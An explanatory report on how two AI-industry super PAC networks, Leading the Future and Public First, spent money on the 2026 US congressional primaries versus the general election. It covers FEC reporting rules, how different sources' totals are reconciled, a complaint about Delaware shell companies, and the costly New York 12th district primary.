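# Why AI super PACs spent far less on the 2026 US general election than on the primaries

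## Super PACs and the two AI networks

Leading the Future and Public First are two networks of political committees that try to shape US regulation of artificial intelligence by influencing who is elected to Congress. Both get much of their money from people in the AI industry, but they want different laws and have paid for advertising against each other. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for the news site The Intercept, reports that they spent a combined $50.7 million on the congressional primaries. By 26 October, they had spent about $8.5 million on the general election, which was eight days away, according to The Intercept's podcast episode *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

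### Two votes for each seat

In most states, each party's voters choose a nominee for Congress in a primary, and the nominees then compete in the general election, which in 2026 fell on 3 November. Primary dates vary by state, and some states hold a runoff if no candidate wins outright.

Independent forecasters rate some general election races as contested, but in many others one party is almost certain to win. In these safe seats, that party's primary effectively decides who wins, so anyone who wants to influence the result has to act before the primary. New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, noted that the Democratic primary there in June would probably settle who replaced the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Fox News reported that Leading the Future had pledged $1.5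 million to support three candidates in Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, all in safe Republican districts.

### What a super PAC may do

A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money to influence elections. An individual may give an ordinary PAC at most $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set up an ordinary PAC in April 2026. It is funded by voluntary donations from employees and gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

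A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions, except federal contractors and foreign nationals. It may spend any amount for or against a candidate, but it may not give money to a campaign or coordinate its spending with one. Super PACs arose from two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent election spending by corporations, reasoning that such spending creates no risk of a corrupt bargain with a candidate. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning and held that the government has no anticorruption reason to cap contributions to a group that only spends independently.

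A super PAC pays for independent expenditures, which are typically advertisements that openly urge people to elect or defeat a named candidate and that the group makes without help from any candidate or party. If the group consults the campaign, the law treats the advertisement as an in-kind contribution, and the ordinary contribution limits apply.

Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance rules, on two timetables. Their regular reports, many of them quarterly, list donors, payments and cash on hand, which is the money a committee still holds at the end of the period. They must report independent expenditures sooner. According to FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee has 48 hours to report once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. After the 20th day before the election, which in 2026 was 14 October, the threshold drops to $1,000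 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each notice lists the payee, the amount, the purpose, the election and the candidate supported or opposed, according to FEC's *48-hour reports*. Committees must separate primary and general election spending in these notices, so a journalist can total each before anyone has voted.

Nonprofits make the money harder to trace. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy organisation that does not have to publish its donors. It can give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit, rather than the people who fund it, as the donor. It can also make independent expenditures itself, and under the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* it must report those of $10,000 or more. But ads that promote a policy without mentioning candidates are not independent expenditures, so the money spent on them does not appear in any count of spending on candidates.

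### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the older of the two networks, went public on 25 August 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that day. Its launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its list of backers began with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, works for much of the Republican leadership in Congress, and Vlasto is a former aide to two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. The founders planned from the start to spend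 on both primaries and general elections.

Most of the promised money was to come from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and from the Brockmans. Each pair pledged $50 million, according to Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), a review for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. *Leading the Future*, a page of researcher Molly White's election money tracker at Citation Needed, lists the payments. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026, fulfilling their pledge. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in September 2025, together covering half of their pledge. Those four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that the tracker shows for the network's super PACs. Leading the Future has announced larger totals, including more than $140 million by April 2026 according to Axios' *AI influence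 network takes shape as cash piles up*, but that figure includes affiliated groups, some of which don't publish their accounts.

Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It sent each group $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), $10 million in the second. White's tracker also lists Building the Future, a late addition that backs supporters of data centres and began advertising in mid-October. The party split lets the network help friendly candidates on both sides without asking them to accept help from a committee tied to the other party. Citation Needed traces this design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future.

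Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), operates alongside the super PACs. It runs advertising about legislation, mainly in favour of federal rather than state rules, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described when the group launched.

People often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC because of Brockman's gifts, but the company rejects the description. In a statement of 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had donated to no super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, challenged that account in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Its reporters had a text message in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American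 AI, counted OpenAI among four funders of his project. They also noted that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI replied that Lehane's role had ended. Leamer's message is hard to reconcile with the funding denials, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI funded his group because it publishes no donor list. Public filings do show that the money the Brockmans gave to the super PAC was their own.

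### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the rival network in late 2025. They presented it as an answer to the industry's $100 million campaign against AI rules, according to a news digest from the Institute for Family Studies. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. A third super PAC, called Public First, collects donations and passes them on.

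Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Carson heads, sits above all three. It keeps its donors private and funds super PACs, whereas in Leading the Future's network a super PAC with named donors sits at the top and helps to fund a nonprofit. Public First Action said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter alone. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group whose main demand of AI companies is openness funds campaigns with money from undisclosed donors. The article granted that the method is common in Washington, and that voters' interest in knowing who pays for an advertisement differs from their interest in knowing how a powerful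 AI model behaves.

Anthropic is the only publicly known large donor to the nonprofit Public First Action, and it disclosed its gifts itself. Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million on 12 February. Some early coverage took this for campaign money, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). When the company gave another $20 million on 21 July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action may not use them to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election. So none of Anthropic's $40 million should appear in the spending on candidates. The restriction may have less effect in practice, though, because $40 million for policy work can free more of other donors' money for elections.

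Anthropic's staff, by contrast, gave directly to a super PAC under no such restriction. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its second-quarter filing, lists a $1 million gift on 4 May 2026 from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Of the $3.41 million the committee received that quarter, about $3.15 million came from Amodei and other Anthropic employees, and another $255,000 came from one employee of Google DeepMind and one of OpenAI. The committee bought no advertising itself with the money but passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

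### The quarrel over state laws

The networks differ most over preemption, in which a federal statute overrides state laws. Several states have passed AI laws but Congress has not agreed on a general one, so a preemptive statute could remove most existing AI rules, and how much replaced them would depend on the drafting. In 2025, Republicans tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, and later attempts also failed. Even so, Steve Scalise, the party's leader in the House, said in July 2026 that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The same article judged that no AI bill was likely to pass before the end of the year. If so, both networks were mainly spending to influence the Congress that would take office in January 2027.

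Leading the Future bases its case on competition with China and economic growth. In its launch statement, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from the public, and Moffatt and Vlasto described the stakes as "economic growth, national security, and global leadership". In its view, developers will build more slowly if they must follow different rules in every state, and an early advertisement from the network warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Vlasto told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". A commentary in Fortune (2026) disputed the premise, arguing that the few states that have acted are in effect already setting a common national standard.

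Public First bases its case on the dangers of AI. Carson told CNBC that AI models have great benefits, but "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". The network wants AI companies to be open about how they manage risks, and it supports export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards. Stewart has said that protecting children, defending American workers and keeping the most advanced technology from adversaries such as China are not partisan issues. Both networks therefore appeal to the rivalry with China. Critics suspect that Anthropic is backing rules that would suit its own business. The company replied in its February announcement that good AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

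The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Carson accepts that preemption would be natural once Washington had a comprehensive law, and Vlasto denies that his network opposes state laws in general. He cites its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. But Leading the Future supported that law only after Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties. It also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had championed the stronger version, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, while Public First's Democratic arm spent heavily to help him.

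## What The Intercept counted, and how well the figures hold up

Matt Sledge, a politics reporter at The Intercept, compared the two networks' spending on the primaries and the general election in an article published on 29 October 2026. He took the spending figures from FEC records and used independent race ratings to separate contested races from safe ones. Of the $50.7 million spent on the primaries, $21.3 million was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores in New York's 12th district. Only 5% of the networks' direct expenditures had gone to contested general election races. The $8.5 million total for the general election comes from a podcast page that The Intercept published on 30 October.

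Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of that $8.5 million and Public First spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a news site's summary of Sledge's article. Public First began spending on the general election only a few days before the 26 October cut-off, while Leading the Future had started in the summer. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $252,901 on 2 July to support Kevin Hern in the general election for an Oklahoma Senate seat, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*.

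The Intercept is not neutral about OpenAI, which it has been suing in federal court since 2024 over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT. It disclosed the suit alongside its findings, as Bot Mutiny noted. Readers can check the numbers against the notices the FEC publishes. Sledge's explanations for the drop need more caution, because they came from outside observers and rivals of the industry's main network. One of these sources, Rick Claypool, works for Public Citizen, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate super PACs.

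### How large the drop was

By 26 October the networks had spent about six times as much on the primaries as on the general election. One Manhattan primary accounts for half of the $42.2 million difference. Without it, primary spending falls to $29.4 million, about 3.5 times the general election total.

The combined ratio also hides a difference between the networks. Citation Needed's tracker showed that Public First had spent $23.3 million across 14 races by 22 October, about when it began spending on the general election, so nearly all of it must have gone to primaries. Subtracting that $23.3 million from Sledge's $50.7 million leaves about $27.4 million for Leading the Future. In the table, the New York figures for each network come from the same tracker, and the ratios are calculated from the other rows.

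| | Leading the Future | Public First | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.4M | $23.3M | $50.7M |
| New York's 12th district alone | $8.2M | $13.2M | $21.3M |
| General election, to 26 October | $7.4M | $1.1M | $8.5M |
| Ratio of primary to general | 3.7 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Ratio without New York's 12th | 2.6 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

A few hundred thousand dollars more or less in general election spending would change Public First's ratios a lot, but the contrast with Leading the Future is too large to be due to rounding. Leading the Future cut its spending, but Public First's fell much further in proportion and had almost stopped. Headlines about the drop were mostly about Leading the Future, which is the larger network and had far more money in its super PACs.

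### Whether the percentages agree

Sledge's 5% is a share of the $59.2 million the networks had spent directly on races, including primaries, so about $3 million had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny also cites a figure for Leading the Future alone, which had put 31% of its general election money into races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne classified as contested. That is about $2.3 million. If both percentages are right, Public First must have spent roughly $700,000 of its $1.1 million on contested races.

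It probably did. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $600,000 that Public First spent against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman defending a contested seat in Colorado. With Leading the Future's $2.3 million, that makes $2.9 million, or 4.9% of the total. White wrote on 4 November, so Public First may have spent some of the $600,000 after Sledge's cut-off. Still, the percentages match the dollar figures about as closely as rounding allows.

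About a third of the networks' general election money had gone to contested races. That was only 5% of all their spending, mainly because the general election accounted for just 14% of the total. Sledge was right that Leading the Future favoured safe seats in the general election, but only by about two to one.

The result also depends heavily on how forecasters rated one race. By 26 October, all of Leading the Future's spending in contested races had gone to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. If forecasters had rated that seat safe, the 5% would have dropped to about 1%. There is also no standard line between contested and safe races. White's *Election results* counts a race as contested if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party, but not if they rate it "likely" for one side. Graham lost, so the rating of that race as contested turned out to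 be sound.

### What the last eight days added

The count stopped eight days before the vote, so it understates general election spending. The primary total includes the final week of every primary, when advertising is usually heavy, but the general election total omits that week. Sledge acknowledged that a late burst of spending was possible.

Leading the Future later spent more on the general election, but still far less than on primaries. Two days after the vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cited a figure from the magazine WIRED that put the network's general election spending at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats. Citation Needed's tracker supports this figure. By early December, it had recorded $37.6 million in spending by the network across 50 races. Subtracting the $27.4 million spent on primaries leaves $10.2 million.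 The network therefore increased its general election spending by more than a third after 26 October, which lowered its ratio of primary to general election spending from 3.7 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.

The 26 October figure of $1.1 million for Public First is a minimum. It brings the two networks' combined general-election spending to at least $11.3 million and lowers the overall ratio to at most about 4.5 to 1, or 2.6 to 1 without the New York race.

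All AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reported from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million and Public First's $23.3 million in primaries leaves about $18 million, which is the most Public First could have spent on the general election. It must have spent less, since several other AI groups were also advertising. Even at $18 million, the networks would have spent nearly twice as much on the primaries as on the general election, so spending did drop, though by how much is uncertain.

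All counts made in October and November relied on the 24-hour and 48-hour notices, which leave out overheads and transfers. The post-election reports include both and cover 15 October to 23 November, but they were filed later. The super PAC MAGA Inc., for example, filed its report on 3 December.

### Why other totals differ

Published totals for the AI industry's political spending in 2026 range from under $25 million to $250 million, mainly because they cover different groups and dates. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), a watchlist from a group critical of the technology industry, covers 17 committees and uses tax agency records as well as the FEC's. Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) uses Tech Influence Watch's total for all AI-focused committees in federal races. Citation Needed's *Networks* gives separate figures for Leading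 the Future and Public First. The NPR report carried by Michigan Public takes its figure for Leading the Future from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign finance data. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency together.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Whose spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Tech Oversight Project | 17 committees | over $54M |
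| 22 June | Michigan Public, from OpenSecrets | Leading the Future | $23.5M |
| Early July | Citation Needed | The two networks | $45.5M |
| 16 August | Jenkins, from Tech Influence Watch | All AI-focused committees, federal races | $55.5M |
| 26 October | The Intercept | The two networks | $59.2M |
| 5 November | Stan, from Tech Influence Watch | All AI super PACs, congressional races | $79M |
| 13 November | White | AI and crypto super PACs | $250M |

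Counts of the same spending made at about the same time nearly agree. OpenSecrets put Leading the Future's spending at $23.5 million in late June, and Citation Needed put it at $24.7 million in early July. The largest total, $250 million, is also consistent with the others. White reported that crypto groups spent $170 million of it, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is some $17 million or $18 million more than the two networks spent, and the difference came mostly from other AI groups.

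Combining AI and crypto spending can reverse the apparent finding. White wrote the day after the election that nearly three-quarters of the crypto and AI money had gone to contested races, which seems to contradict Sledge's 5%. The figures differ because crypto money dominates the combined total. Crypto groups spent over $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio, more than both AI networks had spent on all their races by late October.

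Runoffs are another source of disagreement. The form on which committees report independent expenditures has boxes for the primary, the general election and "Other (specify)", as shown in a notice that Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026), Public First's Democratic arm, filed on 10 June. Anyone adding up the notices therefore has to decide where a runoff belongs. White's tracker counts runoffs with the primaries, which makes sense because they settle a party's nomination. The choice matters for Graham, who went through a runoff before the general election. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money for Graham across both votes, and a day later Stan put the network's support at $4.8 million. Sledge's percentages imply only about $2.3 million for the general election by 26 October. The rest was runoff money or late spending, so assigning all of it to November would overstate the general election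 total.

Money that passes from one committee to another can also be counted twice. This would happen if the sums that Leading the Future's lead committee passed to its party arms were added to what those arms spent on advertising. For this reason, White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that donations, committee receipts and election spending "aren't additive". Sledge's count of independent expenditures avoids the problem because only the committee that buys the advertisement reports the expenditure.

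Duplicate entries are harder to rule out. Citation Needed lists six purchases of digital advertising for Bores by Jobs and Democracy PAC between 15 and 17 June, each for exactly $294,142, or about $1.8 million in all. They may be equal instalments of one large purchase, or the committee may have reported some purchases more than once. If any are duplicates, the primary total is slightly too high, but removing five of the six would still leave it above $49 million.

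A larger amount lies outside the count. Leading the Future's super PACs raised $80.8 million, spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures and, according to Stan, ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. They therefore spent more than $20 million on something other than advertising for or against congressional candidates. Some of it would have gone on overheads and gifts to other groups. For example, Michigan Public reported that the network helped to fund a PAC backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Sledge measured a drop only in the congressional advertising, not in total spending.

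### The Delaware companies

The notices also show little about who received Leading the Future's money. Its party arms paid nearly everything to two new companies in Delaware about which the public knows almost nothing. By contrast, the 10 June notice from Jobs and Democracy PAC lists Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California, as the payee for about $209,000 of digital work.

Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC about this on 5 May 2026. By then Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes both companies as existing only on paper. Both were formed on the same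 day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending heavily, and list mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

The legal argument depends on whether the companies do the work themselves. Committees may hire a firm that in turn hires others. But according to Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, federal law forbids a committee to use a shell company to hide the businesses it is really paying, and requires a committee that pays through one to name those businesses and what they supplied. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) contends that neither company appears to be a genuine arm's-length vendor. The evidence is circumstantial: the companies' shared registration date, their lack of any public presence, and a range of services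 that would be surprising from a firm a few weeks old.

The watchdog suggests two possible motives. Consultants may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation, and firms that serve one party risk losing clients if they are seen helping the other. Leading the Future told WIRED that its practices are legal, according to Bot Mutiny, but did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

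The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge since the previous December, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, for a total of $38.7 million. Even after the election, Citation Needed showed only $35 million in independent expenditures by the two committees. Some of the difference may be consulting, which Bot Mutiny lists among the reported services and which need not count as an independent expenditure. Outsiders cannot tell, because they can trace the payments only as far as the two companies.

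A hidden subcontractor does not change the total for either the primaries or the general election, because each notice still gives the amount, the candidate and the election. But outsiders cannot see who made the advertisements, what they charged or whether they also worked for the candidates they were promoting.

When Sledge wrote, the FEC could not rule on the complaint because it lacked a quorum, meaning it had too few commissioners to act. Even a full commission might not resolve the matter, because no more than three of its six members may belong to one party and it often deadlocks. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported that divisions among the commissioners had blocked almost 30 investigations of Donald Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended. One complaint that the agency closed had alleged much the same practice, the use of two limited liability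 companies to mask millions of dollars in payments to Trump family members or to vendors controlled by campaign staff.

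## The primaries: where $50.7 million went

By early July, the networks had spent about $45 million of the $50.7 million on around 40 House and Senate candidates. In most races, one network spent between $250,000 and $1.5 million and the other stayed out. The main exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where they spent $21.3 million against each other.

The table shows the main races outside that district. Most of the sums come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of committees' filings up to 22 June.

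| Vote | Race | Candidate | Network | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Texas 10th (R) | Chris Gober | Leading the Future | $748,000 | Won outright |
| 3 March | Texas 8th (R) | Jessica Steinmann | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won outright |
| 3 March | North Carolina 1st (R) | Laurie Buckhout | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Won by 5 points |
| 3 March | North Carolina 4th (D) | Valerie Foushee | Public First | $1.6M | Won narrowly |
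| 17 March | Illinois 8th (D) | Melissa Bean | Leading the Future | $1.14M | Won |
| 17 March | Illinois 2nd (D) | Jesse Jackson Jr. | Leading the Future | $1.43M | Lost |
| 19 May | Georgia 1st (R) | James Kingston | Leading the Future | $960,000 | Won outright |
| 19 May | Kentucky Senate (R) | Andy Barr | Leading the Future | $676,000 | Won 64–28 |
| 26 May | Texas 35th runoff (R) | Carlos De La Cruz | Public First | $1.49M | Won 58–42 |
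| 26 May | Texas 9th runoff (R) | Alex Mealer | Public First | $708,000 | Won 69–31 |
| 26 May | Texas 19th runoff (R) | Tom Sell | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Won 66–34 |
| 26 May | Texas 33rd runoff (D) | Colin Allred | Public First | $400,000 | Won 55–45 |
| 2 June | Montana 1st (R) | Aaron Flint | Leading the Future | $877,000 | Won |
| 23 June | Utah 1st (D) | Ben McAdams | Leading the Future | $1.13M | Won |
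| 23 June | New York 15th (D) | Ritchie Torres | Leading the Future | over $1M | Won |

### March: Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

In Texas, Leading the Future looked for open Republican seats and backed people who were already ahead. Gober and Steinmann both avoided runoffs by winning more than half the vote in crowded fields, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded from this that neither race had ever been close. In the 19th district, around Lubbock, the network stayed out of the first round and began spending on Sell only after he had taken 40%, more than double any rival's share, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It also spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who became the nominee in the 32nd district when the runner-up dropped out of the runoff.

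Public First took on harder races in Texas. All three of its candidates there went to runoffs, and Allred faced a sitting member of Congress, Julie Johnson. The network spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the March vote and about $1 million more before the runoff. None of the three runoffs was very close.

Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina was close. With 99% of the vote counted, the incumbent led Nida Allam, a challenger from the left, by just over 1,000 votes, according to Michigan Public's *North Carolina Rep. Valerie Foushee holds narrow lead over challenger Nida Allam* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had spent about $1.6 million on Foushee, much of it in the final days, while her own campaign had reported raising just over $550,000. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives only $1.27 million for the district, but it lists another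 $338,000 for Foushee under the neighbouring 6th, apparently because of a filing error. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress", Allam said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. The phrase "AI lobby" doesn't make clear that the money came from the network that wants more regulation. With a margin that small, the $1.6 million could well have decided the race, which is true of few other primaries on either network's list.

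Leading the Future had one win and one loss in Illinois. It spent $1.14 million on Bean, a former congresswoman and investment banker, according to totals from Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy group. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* reported that Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other House candidate. That makes it hard to credit the AI money with the result.

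Jackson, a former congressman who pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner, despite Leading the Future's money. Transformer shows $1.43 million spent for Jackson and nothing against him. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported that the rival network's Jobs and Democracy had spent about $1 million against him, which would have put the networks on opposite sides of a second race, after New York's 12th. But the committee had retracted that spending on 7 March, ten days before the vote, by amending every item to zero.

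### Spring and early summer

On 19 May, five candidates backed by the networks won primaries in Georgia, Kentucky, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Leading the Future backed four of them, including Val Hoyle, a sitting congresswoman from Oregon who took 78% of the vote. Public First backed the fifth, Bob Brooks, a firefighter who won a four-way Democratic primary in Pennsylvania's 7th district with 42% after the network spent $263,000.

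Leading the Future then turned to sitting Democrats. Through Think Big, its Democratic arm, it spent $662,000 on Rob Menendez in New Jersey and $599,000 on Jimmy Panetta in California. Each total included a $556,000 digital advertising purchase. The network reported the same amount for McAdams in Utah and, on the day after the New York primary, for Thomas James Feely, a Republican in Arizona. The identical amounts suggest that the network was buying a standard package rather than working out what each race needed.

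In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern for the Senate nomination. Public First's Republican arm spent $808,000 and Leading the Future's spent $221,000. Hern was the strong favourite, so neither network can have been trying to change the outcome. Because they disagree about preemption, he may vote against what at least one of them wants.

### What the advertisements said

Viewers could easily have missed the ads' connection to AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future funded a video that called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, with videos for De La Cruz and Allred that took opposite attitudes to Donald Trump, and none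 of the four videos mentioned AI.

Other advertisements were bland. One quoted by News Times (2026) praised Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". In Illinois, the commercials promised resistance to Trump and support for liberal policies. Advertisements that mentioned technology usually did so in patriotic terms. The one for Gober mentioned investment in Texas technology to "defeat China", and the one for Steinmann said she would "promote and advance American innovation".

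Groups with a narrow cause often campaign on whatever voters already care about. Political Bytes (2026) described the AI networks' advertising this way, noting that it used immigration and health care. The networks wanted particular people in Congress, and an advertisement can help elect someone without persuading anyone about preemption. The Texas Tribune pointed to a second reason for campaigning on other issues: polls show that most voters are sceptical of AI and oppose data centres near their homes.

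That second reason fits Leading the Future better than Public First. Public First wants stricter safeguards, a position most voters would like, yet its advertisements for Allred and De La Cruz also avoided AI. Voters' lack of interest explains why both networks avoided the subject. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The networks may also have been embarrassed about the source of their money, since committee names like American Mission and Defending Our Values don't reveal it.

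In New York, an early advertisement against Alex Bores openly criticised the state's AI law and warned of a patchwork of state rules. Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at the data analysis company Palantir, a criticism that would appeal to Manhattan Democrats who dislike the company's contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had resigned over the ICE contracts, but Politico found that he had kept some of the company's stock until January 2026.

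### New York's 12th district

Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former software engineer, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. According to CNBC, Leading the Future made him its main target largely because he had pushed for the stricter version of the bill. He was the only candidate the network spent heavily to defeat.

By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Jobs and Democracy had responded with an initial $450,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson for the committee said the attackers wanted to end Bores's career in retaliation for the RAISE Act. Leading the Future replied that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes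 midterm race* reported that both networks had shared private polls with it in March, and that Bores led in Public First's polling but not in Leading the Future's.

Think Big was ahead until June, when it reported spending $2.1 million on new attacks in a single filing. Jobs and Democracy then overtook it, raising its own total from $3 million at the end of May to $10.8 million the day before the vote. Jobs and Democracy bought television time, newspaper pages, digital billboards and a billboard on a truck. Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million against Bores. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

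The money on Bores's side also became a liability. In a debate on 4 June, fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher said that Bores "only wants to tell you half the story" by talking about the AI company trying to defeat him while leaving out Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

Lasher won on 23 June with 39%. Bores took 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and lost by about 5,000 votes. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. No AI company's allies had spent heavily on Lasher, but he was the retiring congressman's chosen successor. A super PAC funded entirely by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he had once worked for, also spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

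Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### How much was spent for Bores

Published figures for spending against Bores agree closely, but those for spending in support of him range from $11 million to $21 million because they cover different committees and dates. The $13 million and $21 million figures in the table are larger totals minus Leading the Future's $8.1 million.

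| Spent for Bores | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $11M | West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* | Public First alone, before the last filings |
| About $13M | Sledge | Public First alone |
| About $15M | Stan | Attributed to Public First; probably includes allies |
| $19M | Rogelberg | All "pro-safety" AI super PACs |
| About $21M | WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) | All AI and technology groups |

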